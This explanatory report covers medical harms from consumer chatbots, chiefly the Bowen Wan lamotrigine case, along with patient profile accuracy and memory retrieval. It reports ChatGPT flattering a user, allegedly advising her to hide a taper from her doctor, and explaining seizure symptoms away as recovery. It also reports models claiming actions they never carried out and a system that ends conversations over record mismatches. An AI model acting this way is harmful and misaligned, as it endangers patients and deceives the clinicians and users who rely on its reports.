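AMIE has since been tested with real patients in a small study at a US academic medical centre. It took their histories before urgent-care appointments while human supervisors watched every conversation, and the supervisors never had to stop one. Google has also launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). Nobody supervises a consumer assistant's conversations, so the checks have to work without a supervisor.

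## What has happened when people changed or stopped medicines with a chatbot's help?

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. In the weeks before, she had been reducing her anti-seizure medicine, lamotrigine, from 400 mg a day towards zero, using schedules ChatGPT had written. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Her case is unusually well documented because The New York Times obtained her complete chat record, more than 270,000 messages over three years.

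### Bowen Wan

Wan's doctors diagnosed epilepsy when she was 14. 新周刊's *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026) reports that she had stopped her medicine twice before she used a chatbot. At 17, just before university, she stopped and the seizures came back. In 2021 a new drug left her exhausted and struggling for words in all three of her languages, so she stopped taking it within three weeks and saw another doctor.

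By late 2025 lamotrigine had cut her seizures to a few a month. She had spent most of the previous four years on medical leave from Amazon and rarely went out. She started using ChatGPT in 2023, came to think of it as a friend, and by 2025 was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week in Chinese.

The first medicine she changed with its help was an antidepressant. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, agreed to switch her to another but told her the dose she wanted was too small to work. She asked ChatGPT whether they could cut up the pills without telling the doctor. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that it told her she absolutely could, and that some doctors tacitly allow this kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard the term. Poolos said later that he hadn't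 known ChatGPT was helping to write her messages to him.

In November 2025 Amazon told Wan she would lose her job. She needed a new one by mid-February to stay in the United States, and she worried that lamotrigine would slow her speech in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about taking less. 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), which summarises the Times investigation, describes a conversation of several hours in which ChatGPT advised her to see a doctor but gradually shifted to praising her for managing her own medicine. When she said she distrusted doctors, ChatGPT told her their advice was often meant to avoid risk. It produced new schedules as she continued to ask questions.

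After she began the taper, she described trouble reading and gaps in her awareness. Once she was on the sofa with her computer, then found herself in bed with no idea what had happened in between. Some of her earlier seizures had been like that. ChatGPT attributed the reading trouble to her brain moving from control by the drug to regulating itself, and called the gap a "low-power mode" before sleep. The Times found that she expressed worry about the taper at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a professional, but in many conversations about dangerous symptoms it did not.

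Near the end she asked whether she should go back on the medicine and reduce it more slowly. ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in her last message, on the night of 11 February, she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous. A friend her parents had sent to the apartment found her body three days later.

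### Established facts and allegations

Almost all the quotations in the press come from the Times's reading of the logs and are translated from Chinese. OpenAI did not dispute them in its reported reply.

The complaint alleges that the plan began on 16 January and was to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper at a doctor's appointment on 29 January and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level. The Times account supports part of this, since it describes ChatGPT approving of her decision to keep the plan from her primary care doctor. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) adds the allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

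The parents also suggest that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse because Wan wrote in Chinese. 新周刊 cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5-turbo gave unsafe answers to seven of 315 harmful questions in Chinese (2.22%) and two in English (0.63%). The study is weak support because these counts are small and the model is older than the one Wan used.

The complaint lists eight claims against OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, including negligence through the unlicensed practice of medicine and psychology, product liability, failure to warn, and wrongful death. Her parents want damages and a court order changing ChatGPT's safeguards on medical advice. The case is now grouped with other California lawsuits over ChatGPT before a single judge in San Francisco.

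OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available. OpenAI retired that version, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after her estimated date of death. Pusateri said that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and asking for missing context. Tests by Kousar and colleagues support the claim about missing context, but they used single dosing questions, not conversations lasting weeks.

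No court has ruled on the claims by Wan's parents that the taper contributed to her death, that ChatGPT practised medicine, or that OpenAI put user growth ahead of safety. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The lamotrigine level in her body was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. This low level makes it plausible that the taper contributed, but it can't prove it, because SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine every day, and Wan was already at risk before the taper because she had several seizures a month.

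### Why stopping an anti-seizure medicine can kill

During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire together uncontrollably. Lamotrigine makes this less likely by blocking some of the sodium channels that cells need to fire rapidly. It does not remove the tendency to have seizures, so seizures can return or become more frequent when the drug leaves the body. Hospitals sometimes reduce seizure medicines so they can record a patient's seizures, but they do it with staff watching.

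A seizure can kill through a fall or drowning, or by continuing so long that it damages the brain. A death with no such explanation is called sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). It usually follows a convulsive seizure, often at night, after which breathing stops and then the heart. The American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society estimated in their 2017 guideline that SUDEP kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Frequent convulsive seizures are the strongest known risk factor. Someone who lives alone, as Wan did, has nobody to turn them over or call an ambulance.

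The US label for lamotrigine warns against stopping suddenly and recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. A 25-day plan is longer than that minimum, so software that compared the schedule with the label might have approved it. The more serious mistake was taking this patient off the drug at all. Poolos told the Times that he would never have considered it, and that guiding her off a medicine that clearly worked would have been malpractice.

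Telling her to resume her old dose could also have been wrong. Lamotrigine can cause a life-threatening rash, especially when the dose rises too quickly, so many patients who have gone more than about a week without it have to restart at a low dose. When she asked about going back on the medicine, the safe answer was to contact the epilepsy clinic immediately and treat the blank spells as possible seizures.

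### Samuel Nelson and the man who replaced his salt

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental drug overdose in May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that GPT-4o acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach" over repeated conversations (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*). They say he asked it questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere. The complaint's central argument is that the chatbot built on what he had told it before instead of answering each question in isolation (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*).

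Besides changes to the safeguards, Nelson's parents want OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o and halt ChatGPT Health until outside reviewers find it safe, LegalReader reports. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. As in Wan's case, no court has ruled on the claims.

The third case is similar, though it involved diet rather than medicine. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, a toxic compound, for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks before recovering.

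His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it named bromide as one possible substitute for chloride, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for that use, which wasn't what he was asking about.

| Case | Outcome | Model | Still in ChatGPT? | Conversation available? |
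|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | Death, February 2026 | GPT-4o | No, retired February 2026 | Yes, to the Times and the family |
| Nelson | Death, May 2025 | GPT-4o | No, retired February 2026 | Quoted in the complaint |
| Bromide | Poisoning, recovered | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, judging by the dates | No, both gone by April 2025 | No |

These cases can help show how such harm happens, but not how often. Journalists, lawyers and doctors reported them because they ended badly, and there is no matching record of people whom ChatGPT persuaded to stay on a medicine or see a doctor.

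### How many small steps become a dangerous plan

Most chatbots would probably object if someone asked for help going from 400 mg of lamotrigine to nothing without her doctor. Wan got to zero through a series of smaller requests, such as whether she could take a little less, and then whether she could do it a little faster. Spread evenly over 25 days, her taper would have lowered the dose by 16 mg a day, or 4% of the original dose. Software that compares each dose only with the previous day's will register a small change every time. To detect the total reduction, it has to compare the current dose with the one her doctor prescribed.

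The conversation also influences the next answer, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of all the text it is given, including its own earlier replies. After hours of approval, another approving reply fits best. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as the exchange grows. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software also removes parts of it, keeping what is newest and most relevant, so an early warning may no longer be there when the model writes a later reply.

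Models also tend to agree with their users. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that support what they already want. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o had made it too agreeable. Wan wanted to speak fluently in her interviews, and ChatGPT predicted that her speech would improve as the dose fell. It could then explain new symptoms as signs of recovery, and a report of confusion that should have stopped the plan became a reason to continue.

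Her earlier conversations may have mattered too. By January she had already taken, with ChatGPT's approval, an antidepressant at a dose her doctor did not know about. It isn't clear whether the software retrieved that exchange when she asked about lamotrigine, but she would have remembered it, and she had no reason to think it had gone badly.

In ordinary care, somebody usually interrupts this process. Wan's doctors had two chances to do so in late January, at the appointment and the blood test, but missed both because she kept the taper secret. By February, only her conversations with ChatGPT included both her falling dose and her symptoms. If a court finds that ChatGPT advised her to conceal the plan, that advice may have done more harm than any single step in the schedule.

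### OpenAI's rule on medical advice

In their complaint, the parents criticize the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Colliander reports that they argue OpenAI makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a fixed barrier, while the rule against medical advice is only a default that a user can negotiate away.

That description may be wrong about who can change the rule. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Companies that build products on the model can change a developer rule, and users can change a user rule by asking. Context alone can override a guideline. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz), which covers the February 2025 version, lists "Provide information without giving regulated advice" as a developer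 rule. If OpenAI left it at that level, a user like Wan had no authority to switch it off.

She does not seem to have needed a special instruction to make ChatGPT ignore its rules, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that she gave one. She kept asking, and the answers changed. The Model Spec already gives the model's own earlier messages no authority and says they should not affect how it interprets higher rules, but OpenAI says in the same document that its models do not yet fully follow it. The parents' comparison with copyright is a fair criticism of OpenAI's priorities, but moving the medical rule to a higher level would not have helped if the model failed to apply it.

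OpenAI's separate usage policy forbids using the company's tools to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson interprets the 2025 revision as an attempt to limit liability and notes that people can still ask for medical advice. Because the rule governs the customer's conduct, it would be odd to rely on it to protect a patient who asks about her own tablets.

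OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, two days after the Wan lawsuit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Some of the changes could help in a case like Wan's. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what a person intends, and a value called care, which includes following professional norms. The same ideas could also work against her, because she said she intended to stop the drug. A model's response has to account for her wish to keep her career and stay alive.

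Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so it would be surprising if medical advice had moved from a default to a fixed boundary. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI has again said its current models don't fully meet the new version. An earlier change may matter more. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use context to recognise risks that emerge gradually. 新周刊 points out that the announcement focused on suicide, self-harm and violence, and did not make clear whether the change covered someone tapering off a medicine.

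### A protection that no user can switch off

One possible response is to require that users cannot switch off the protections that apply when someone stops a high-risk medicine. Under this rule, the assistant in Wan's case would have recognised lamotrigine from a fixed list and refused to write or speed up a taper that her prescriber had not approved. It would also have treated her blank spells as an emergency, however often she had asked for something else.

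The rule should prevent the assistant from planning an unsupervised withdrawal, but let it say that a symptom could mean the drug is doing harm and send the person to urgent care. A rule against ever telling anyone to stop a medicine would be dangerous, because someone who develops a rash on lamotrigine may need to stop at once, according to the label.

People will also claim that their doctor has agreed to the change, and the assistant usually can't check. If the prescriber has written a schedule, the assistant can explain it, remind the person of each step, and notice if the doses they report are changing faster than planned. It doesn't have to produce its own schedule. If someone says the doctor approved the plan but never wrote it down, the assistant can help them ask the clinic for a written copy.

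A list of high-risk medicines would probably have missed the first warning in Wan's case, because a tiny dose of an antidepressant is not especially dangerous. The question about hiding it from her doctor should have stood out. An assistant should never help a patient deceive the person who prescribes for them, whatever the medicine. Patients may keep things private, but a doctor who wrongly believes that someone is taking a full dose will misinterpret new symptoms and may prescribe another drug because of that mistake.

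In OpenAI's terms, the requirement fits the system level better than the root level, because OpenAI could then relax it in one product while keeping it in ChatGPT. For example, a clinic that helps patients come off medicines might reasonably want an assistant to discuss tapers, with a doctor approving each change.

As with dose limits, separate software should enforce the rule. It could receive only the medicine, the prescribed dose, the dose the person now reports, and any new symptoms, so it would have no history of friendly conversation to stay consistent with. If it found an unapproved reduction, it could block the schedule and either pass the case to a clinician or tell the user to seek care. A determined user could still withhold the facts or go to another chatbot, but Wan did neither, and she repeatedly reported her doses and symptoms in detail.

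### What refusing costs

A chatbot's refusal to discuss stopping a medicine doesn't ensure that the person keeps taking it. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that only about half of patients with chronic diseases in developed countries follow their treatment as prescribed. Wan had stopped twice without a chatbot. If ChatGPT had declined to discuss lamotrigine, she might have stopped again, perhaps all at once, which could have been more dangerous than a gradual reduction. How often people taper alone after a refusal is unknown and would be hard to find out, because they may never contact the assistant again.

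Patients also have a right to the information. A competent adult may refuse treatment even when doctors think that's a bad decision, and needs to know the risks to make it. The lamotrigine label is public. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the company wants to avoid paternalism and that people should have easy access to safety-critical information. Some patients also have good reasons for distrust. Drugs do affect speech and thinking, doctors sometimes dismiss this, and a person with a ten-minute appointment every six months may have nowhere else to take the problem.

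These are strong arguments against a chatbot staying silent, but much weaker arguments for what ChatGPT did. Respecting Wan's choice required telling her the truth about the risk, yet ChatGPT told her that her symptoms were signs of recovery. She also raised doubts at least 158 times, so it is hard to describe the taper as a settled decision that the chatbot merely respected.

An assistant can refuse to write the taper schedule and still be useful. It could have explained what sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is and why the taper raised her risk. It could have told her that if she had already reduced the dose, she should call the clinic that day and avoid being alone, driving, or taking baths. If she had insisted on continuing, it would have been worth repeating these warnings and listing the signs that call for an ambulance.

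ChatGPT could have helped most with the interviews. Poolos might have been able to adjust the dose or its timing, or try another drug, and an employer might have given her more time or written questions. ChatGPT was already drafting her messages to Poolos, who had changed a prescription at her request before.

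## How can a patient profile be kept accurate for years?

Bowen Wan's doctors did not know about her taper, so a health assistant that copied the patient profile from their records would have stored the wrong dose. In other cases the records are correct and the user is mistaken. An assistant therefore needs more than one source for a profile, and a way to resolve conflicts between sources that still works after years of new prescriptions and illnesses.

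### Where entries come from and how they go wrong

Hospital and clinic records supply the most detailed entries, but they tend to keep listing medicines that have been stopped. In *CancelRx case study*, Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at a Wisconsin health system before and after it installed software that notifies the pharmacy when a doctor stops a medicine. Before that, medical assistants were supposed to phone the pharmacy, but most did not always do so. Some could not delete a prescription themselves, so they marked it "not taking". One said the mark "just sits there" while she asks the patient about the same medicine every month.

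Watterson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which stopped medicines caused 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy lists. In another, from 2003, pharmacies dispensed 5% of the medicines that doctors had stopped. The new software helped, but a cancellation could still fail if the patient had moved the prescription to another pharmacy.

A wrong diagnosis can spread through copying. A doctor who orders a scan to rule out heart failure may enter "heart failure" as the reason, and other clinics may import it as a diagnosis. An assistant that finds it in three records could mistake one doctor's suspicion for a diagnosis confirmed three times. The assistant should trace each entry to its origin and count copies as one source.

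Users also make mistakes. They misremember doses, and many call any side effect an allergy. A photograph of a medicine box is weak evidence of what a user currently takes, because the box may be years old or belong to a spouse. The software may also misread the dose, for example reading 2.5 mg as 25 mg.

Watches and other devices add estimates that look like measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) describes how ChatGPT Health gave a columnist's heart health an F based on watch data, then a D once it also had medical records. A profile can usefully keep a heart rate with its time and the device that recorded it, but it should not keep the grade, because the assistant might later treat it as a finding.

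The model's own inferences are the least reliable source of profile information. Lamotrigine suggests epilepsy, but doctors also prescribe it for bipolar disorder. Metformin suggests diabetes, but some women take it for polycystic ovary syndrome. If the assistant stores its guess as a diagnosis, the person may get years of advice about a disease they don't have.

### The pregnancy that ChatGPT guessed

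In the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong*, AI editor Amanda Caswell describes asking ChatGPT whether hormonal changes could explain her irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. ChatGPT replied that she was probably in the first three months of pregnancy. She was actually in perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop, and her husband had had a vasectomy.

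Caswell's article appeared around the launch of Health in ChatGPT, but there is little reason to blame that feature, because the conversation apparently took place before the launch and she mentions no connected records or stored profile. She suspects that ChatGPT followed the words people most often use alongside missed periods, and that her question about hormones led it towards the answer. Both explanations are plausible, but she had no way to test them, so the cause is unknown.

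An accurate profile might have prevented this mistake, because her age and her husband's vasectomy both made pregnancy less likely. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from connected medical records but can create them from health conversations. If ChatGPT had stored "pregnant" after this conversation, the guess could have become permanent and affected later answers about painkillers and X-rays, though Caswell does not report that this happened.

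### How often medicine lists are wrong

*Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) compared three medication lists for each of 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over, who took eight prescribed medicines on average. For the first list, nurses visited the patients at home and wrote down what the patients said they took, without using the doctor's list. The other two lists came from the family doctor's and the pharmacy's records. The lists differed on 22% of the medicines, and 72% of patients had at least one discrepancy.

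About a third of the disagreements concerned the dose, and another third concerned medicines that only the patient had mentioned. Daily medicines had the fewest problems, at 15%, compared with 38% for medicines whose use varies, such as painkillers and inhalers. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers compared only the names of the variable medicines and ignored their doses. The data are from 2010 to 2012, but Bosch-Lenders and colleagues see little reason to expect much improvement since, because Dutch doctors and pharmacists still lack a common medication system.

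Spain has a shared electronic prescription list, but it was also often wrong. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* (García González, Teixeira-da-Silva et al., 2024) covers 1,131 patients in Salamanca in 2018, whose average age was 78. A pharmacist interviewed patients or their carers and checked other records. For 64.5% of patients, the electronic list did not match their actual treatment. Of the 1,654 differences, 44% involved the dose, frequency or route, 35% were medicines listed in error, and 21% were medicines missing from the list.

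More than half of the differences involved drugs that Spanish safety experts class as high-alert for people with chronic illnesses, such as insulin and anticoagulants. García González and colleagues did not count patients who had decided on their own to take a medicine differently, so they would not have counted Wan's secret taper.

*Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* found at least one discrepancy for 66% of patients, or 78% when it included missing prescriptions. Many of the errors came from a one-way connection between doctors' systems and the national register. New prescriptions went from the doctor's system to the register, but if a doctor changed a dose without issuing a new prescription, the register kept the old dose.

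Medication reconciliation means comparing all the lists of a person's medicines with what the person takes, and settling the differences. Giving clinics software for this does not always make the lists more accurate. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* describes a randomised trial with 224 patients at six clinics. In the clinics that used the application, 7.5% of patients had an error-free list, compared with 7.6% in the clinics that did not.

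Asking patients to update the list themselves looks more promising. *Using personal health records for medication continuity during transition of care* reports that a Dutch national record filled automatically from dispensing data contained 67% of patients' medicines, while records that patients were prompted to update contained 82%. These figures come from different studies, so prompting may not explain the whole gap. A consumer assistant can also prompt patients far more often than a clinic can.

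### What a sound entry contains

Each entry needs the fact, its source, its date, its status, the person who confirmed it, and a date for asking again. The fact should be specific, such as "Lisinopril 20 mg, one tablet each morning" rather than "takes something for blood pressure", so that the software can check it against a new prescription or a kidney result.

A single entry for a medicine often combines several facts. *Toward a National Information Model for Medication Orders in Sweden* separates an order, which records a doctor's decision about treatment, from a prescription, which sends that order to a pharmacy. A profile should also record what the pharmacy dispensed and what the person took. These can all differ even when each was entered correctly, and clinicians often need to see the differences.

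Each fact in the profile should have the date it was true as well as the date the software stored it. If a user connects a hospital account today, a kidney result from 2023 should still be dated 2023. A fact's status can be active, stopped or suspected, and anything the model inferred should start as suspected. Confirmation should come from someone in a position to know. A user can confirm which tablet they took today, but a doctor has to confirm a diagnosis of heart failure.

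How often an assistant should recheck a fact depends on how quickly the fact changes. Suppose, for illustration, that each medicine has a 2% chance of changing in any month. If a person takes eight medicines, the chance that the whole list is still right after *m* months is 0.98^(8*m*), which is 62% after three months, 38% after six and 14% after a year. An annual review would be far too infrequent for this person, though it might be enough for someone who takes one tablet and never changes it.

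If the assistant asked about everything each month, people would soon tap "yes" without reading. It can ask more often about high-risk medicines, and about other details only when there is a reason, such as a hospital stay or a packet that should have run out. It never needs to ask again about history that won't change, such as an appendix operation in 1985.

### Writing, correcting and deleting

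Before it writes an entry, the assistant should establish who the fact is about and show the user what it will store. Software then has to check that the change was saved in the database, because a user who reads "I've removed that medicine from your list" has no reason to check. In the PatientAgentBench tests, Vatanparvar and colleagues found that the weakest models reported actions they had never carried out.

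A profile entry can be useful before anyone confirms it. If a user mentions a swollen throat after an antibiotic, the assistant should warn against that drug immediately, while a doctor works out what happened. Removing the warning should require stronger evidence than an unconfirmed remark that the allergy "turned out to be nothing."

A correction applies to an entry that was never true. The software should mark the entry as an error, stop using it, and recheck anything that depended on it. If the profile listed the wrong kidney result for a month, the assistant may have given unsafe advice during that time and should tell the user which answers to disregard.

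When an entry stops being true, it needs an end date. If a doctor replaces one tablet with another, the old one stays in the profile, marked as stopped, with the reason. Without that history, the assistant could not warn the user if another doctor prescribes the old tablet.

Deleting a fact is hard because it gets copied into summaries, memories and old conversations. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but information that has already entered a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. A deleted entry can also return the next time the hospital's data syncs, unless the software keeps a minimal note that the user rejected it. If the entry is a severe allergy, the assistant should explain the danger of deleting it before doing so, even where the user has a legal right to have it deleted.

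### Why an empty allergy field is not an answer

An allergy field may be blank because the user has no allergies, nobody asked, the user declined to answer, or the import skipped a free-text note where the doctor wrote "penicillin: throat swelling". FHIR, the standard many hospitals use to exchange records, has separate codes for a list that is empty because there is nothing known to record and one that is empty because nobody asked.

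The assistant should treat a blank allergy field as unknown and ask about allergies before it gives guidance about a new medicine. "Has any medicine ever given you a rash, swelling or trouble breathing?" works better than "Any allergies?", because some people don't think of a reaction to a tablet as an allergy. If the answer is no, the entry should read "none known" with the date of the answer, since a person can develop an allergy later. A blank field in the records of a newly connected hospital must never overwrite an allergy already in the profile.

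Allergy lists also contain false entries. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 10% of patients report a penicillin allergy, but under 1% of the population truly has one. A false entry can keep someone from getting the best antibiotic for years. The assistant can suggest allergy testing, but should keep the warning until a clinician has ruled the allergy out.

### Example: three accounts of a blood-pressure tablet

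Blood-pressure medicines often cause this kind of confusion. In a Jordanian hospital study, *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation*, they accounted for 33.7% of discrepancies, more than any other group. Suppose that the 64-year-old woman with diabetes also takes one, and that on 5 December her assistant has this information:

| Source | Date | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | 12 March | Lisinopril 10 mg once a day, active |
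| Pharmacy record | 3 November | Losartan 50 mg, 30 tablets collected |
| Pharmacy record | 24 November | Lisinopril 20 mg, 30 tablets collected |
| The woman | 5 December | One tablet each morning; the doctor changed it in October because of a cough |

Simple rules fail here. Both the newest record and most of the records overall point to lisinopril, which her doctor has apparently replaced. Her own account points to losartan, but the 30 tablets collected on 3 November would have run out on 2 December.

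The assistant should ask her to photograph every blood-pressure box in the house and say which tablet she took this morning. Suppose the photograph shows an empty losartan box and a lisinopril box with three tablets gone. When the losartan ran out, she opened the lisinopril, which the pharmacy had supplied on an old repeat prescription that nobody cancelled. She is taking one tablet each morning, as she said, but it is now lisinopril, the drug that gave her the cough.

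Next, the assistant should ask whether she has taken both losartan and lisinopril on the same day, because the combination can damage the kidneys and raise potassium. It should also ask about swelling of the face, lips or tongue, a rare reaction to lisinopril that needs an ambulance. If she has neither problem, she should call the clinic or pharmacy today to get more losartan, ask what to take until it arrives, and have the repeat prescription for lisinopril cancelled. The assistant shouldn't choose between the tablets for her.

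Until the clinic replies, the profile should look like this:

| Fact | Status | Source | Confirmed by | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losartan 50 mg each morning | Prescribed, but not taken since 2 December | Pharmacy; user | Clinic not yet reached | Tomorrow |
| Lisinopril 20 mg | Reportedly stopped in October; taken 3 to 5 December | User; photograph | Clinic not yet reached | Tomorrow |
| Lisinopril 10 mg | Old dose, replaced | Hospital; pharmacy | Clinic not yet reached | When the clinic replies |
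| Cough with lisinopril | Suspected side effect, not an allergy | User | Clinic not yet reached | Next appointment |

If the software stored only "losartan 50 mg, active", a doctor investigating a high blood-pressure reading that week could not see that the patient had missed three days of doses.

### Questions about someone else

A proxy question is one that a user asks for someone else, such as a parent or child. The earlier example of a mother asking about her son's fever showed how using the wrong profile can spoil an answer. A proxy question can also introduce errors into the user's own profile. If the memory system stores the conversation under the mother's name, her profile will list her son's fever, weight and antibiotic as hers, and these can affect answers to her own questions months later.

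Many proxy questions don't show who is ill. Chinese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so a message may read "has a fever, what medicine to take?" Other users copy out a laboratory report without saying it is their father's. The software can compare the name, age and sex on a report with the profile, but for an ordinary question it usually has to ask, "Is this for you?"

If the question is about someone other than the user, the assistant can open that person's profile, if one exists and the user is allowed to see it. Otherwise it can ask for the facts it needs, use them only in that conversation and store nothing. It should do the same when the user won't say whom the question is about. A relative's illness belongs in the user's own profile only as family history. For example, "mother had breast cancer at 45" can matter for the user's screening, but it would be dangerous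 to record the cancer as the user's own.

### A system that ends the conversation

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter approach. Its system, Healink, answers patients' questions after a hospital stay or clinic visit. Healink first sends emergencies such as chest pain to a human clinician. A memory component then compares the question with the patient's stored profile. It ends the conversation, with an explanation, if the question mentions a medicine missing from the prescription record, describes symptoms that do not fit the known diagnosis, or concerns someone else, as in the paper's example of a child patient asking about a grandparent. Another filter blocks replies that discuss any drug the patient has not been prescribed.

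These rules prevent several of the errors described above. The system will not use a child's weight to answer a question about a grandfather's tablets, and if the language model invents a drug name, the filter stops it from reaching the patient.

Guan and colleagues tested Healink on 400 real questions from Chinese patients. GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored each reply out of 10 for how much of the original doctor's answer it covered. One version scored 7.33. Removing the prescription check lowered the score by 0.61, and removing the profile check lowered it by 0.48. In a separate blind review of 85 cases, physicians gave the best version 4.93 out of 6 for accuracy and completeness, compared with 4.33 for the original doctors. Those doctors had been handling 40 to 60 questions a shift.

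Those scores measure the quality of answers, and the study does not report how often Healink ended a conversation wrongly or patients' health outcomes. A randomised trial has begun. All 400 questions came from patients with an established diagnosis and an active prescription, so they were a poor test of how Healink handles incomplete records. Of the 85 blind-reviewed cases, 60 came from paediatrics and child healthcare, and parents presumably wrote most of those questions. Even Healink therefore has to accept a parent's questions when the record belongs to the child.

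The filter that Guan and colleagues call a "deterministic safety guarantee" guarantees only agreement with the prescription record, which can omit medicines the patient takes. Missing medicines made up a fifth of the errors in Salamanca. *Medication Reconciliation as Part of Admission Management* reports that their share in other studies ranged from 25% to almost 80%. In *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, 27 of the 64 people at a transplant clinic were taking something missing from the hospital record, in some cases because their family doctor had prescribed it.

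People often have questions about a medicine in its first few days, when it is most likely to be missing from the record. Shop-bought medicines may never appear there. Healink's rules would have ended the conversation with the 71-year-old man who asked about ibuprofen for his knee, because ibuprofen was not among his prescriptions. Nobody would have warned him about his kidneys, and he might have bought the tablets anyway. The rule about symptoms is even riskier, because a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis may be a side effect or a new disease.

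When a user mentions a medicine that isn't on the profile's list, the assistant should point this out and ask whether the medicine is new and who is taking it before refusing to help. If the user has just started it, the assistant can add it as unconfirmed and check it against the rest of the list. It can then explain known dangers from the label, but leave a missing or disputed dose to the prescriber or pharmacist. If the profile is a child's and the medicine is a grandfather's, the assistant can ask about him without adding anything to the child's record.

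## Do current memory systems retain what matters, such as an allergy?

In tests published in 2026, memory systems often failed to retrieve an allergy or drug warning that the patient had mentioned earlier. A memory system is software that selects what to store from past conversations and what to add to the user's next question. The language model itself keeps no information about a user between conversations, so even a correct profile entry is useless if the memory system does not retrieve it.

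### How a memory system finds an entry

After a conversation, a language model reads the transcript and writes short entries, such as "takes metformin twice a day". A smaller model converts each entry into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. When the user asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding too and compares that with the embedding of every entry. A common measure is cosine similarity, (**q** · **e**) / (|**q**| |**e**|), where **q** and **e** are the embeddings of the question and the entry. The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The software then gives the language model the highest-ranked entries, often five.

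A memory system also has to handle new facts that contradict old ones, such as a changed dose. Mem0, a popular open-source system, removes duplicates and updates conflicting entries, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). It ranks entries by importance, recency and relevance. Overwriting the old dose erases the history, but a system that keeps both doses may retrieve them with no sign of which is current.

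A search based on similarity finds entries about the same subject as the user's question, so it can miss an entry that would make an answer dangerous. "What can I take for a sinus infection?" is much more similar to entries about blocked noses and headaches than to "penicillin made my throat swell". A good model would immediately connect the allergy to the question, but only if it received the entry.

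*MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient with knee pain who asks about taking a painkiller again. The patient's doctor had stopped ibuprofen because it could damage the kidneys when combined with two of the patient's other medicines. One memory system, MemOS, had stored the order to stop and the kidney warning, but it retrieved entries about knee pain and exercise instead. Another, LightMem, retrieved both the old ibuprofen use and the order to stop but didn't mark which was current, and the model approved a single 200 mg dose.

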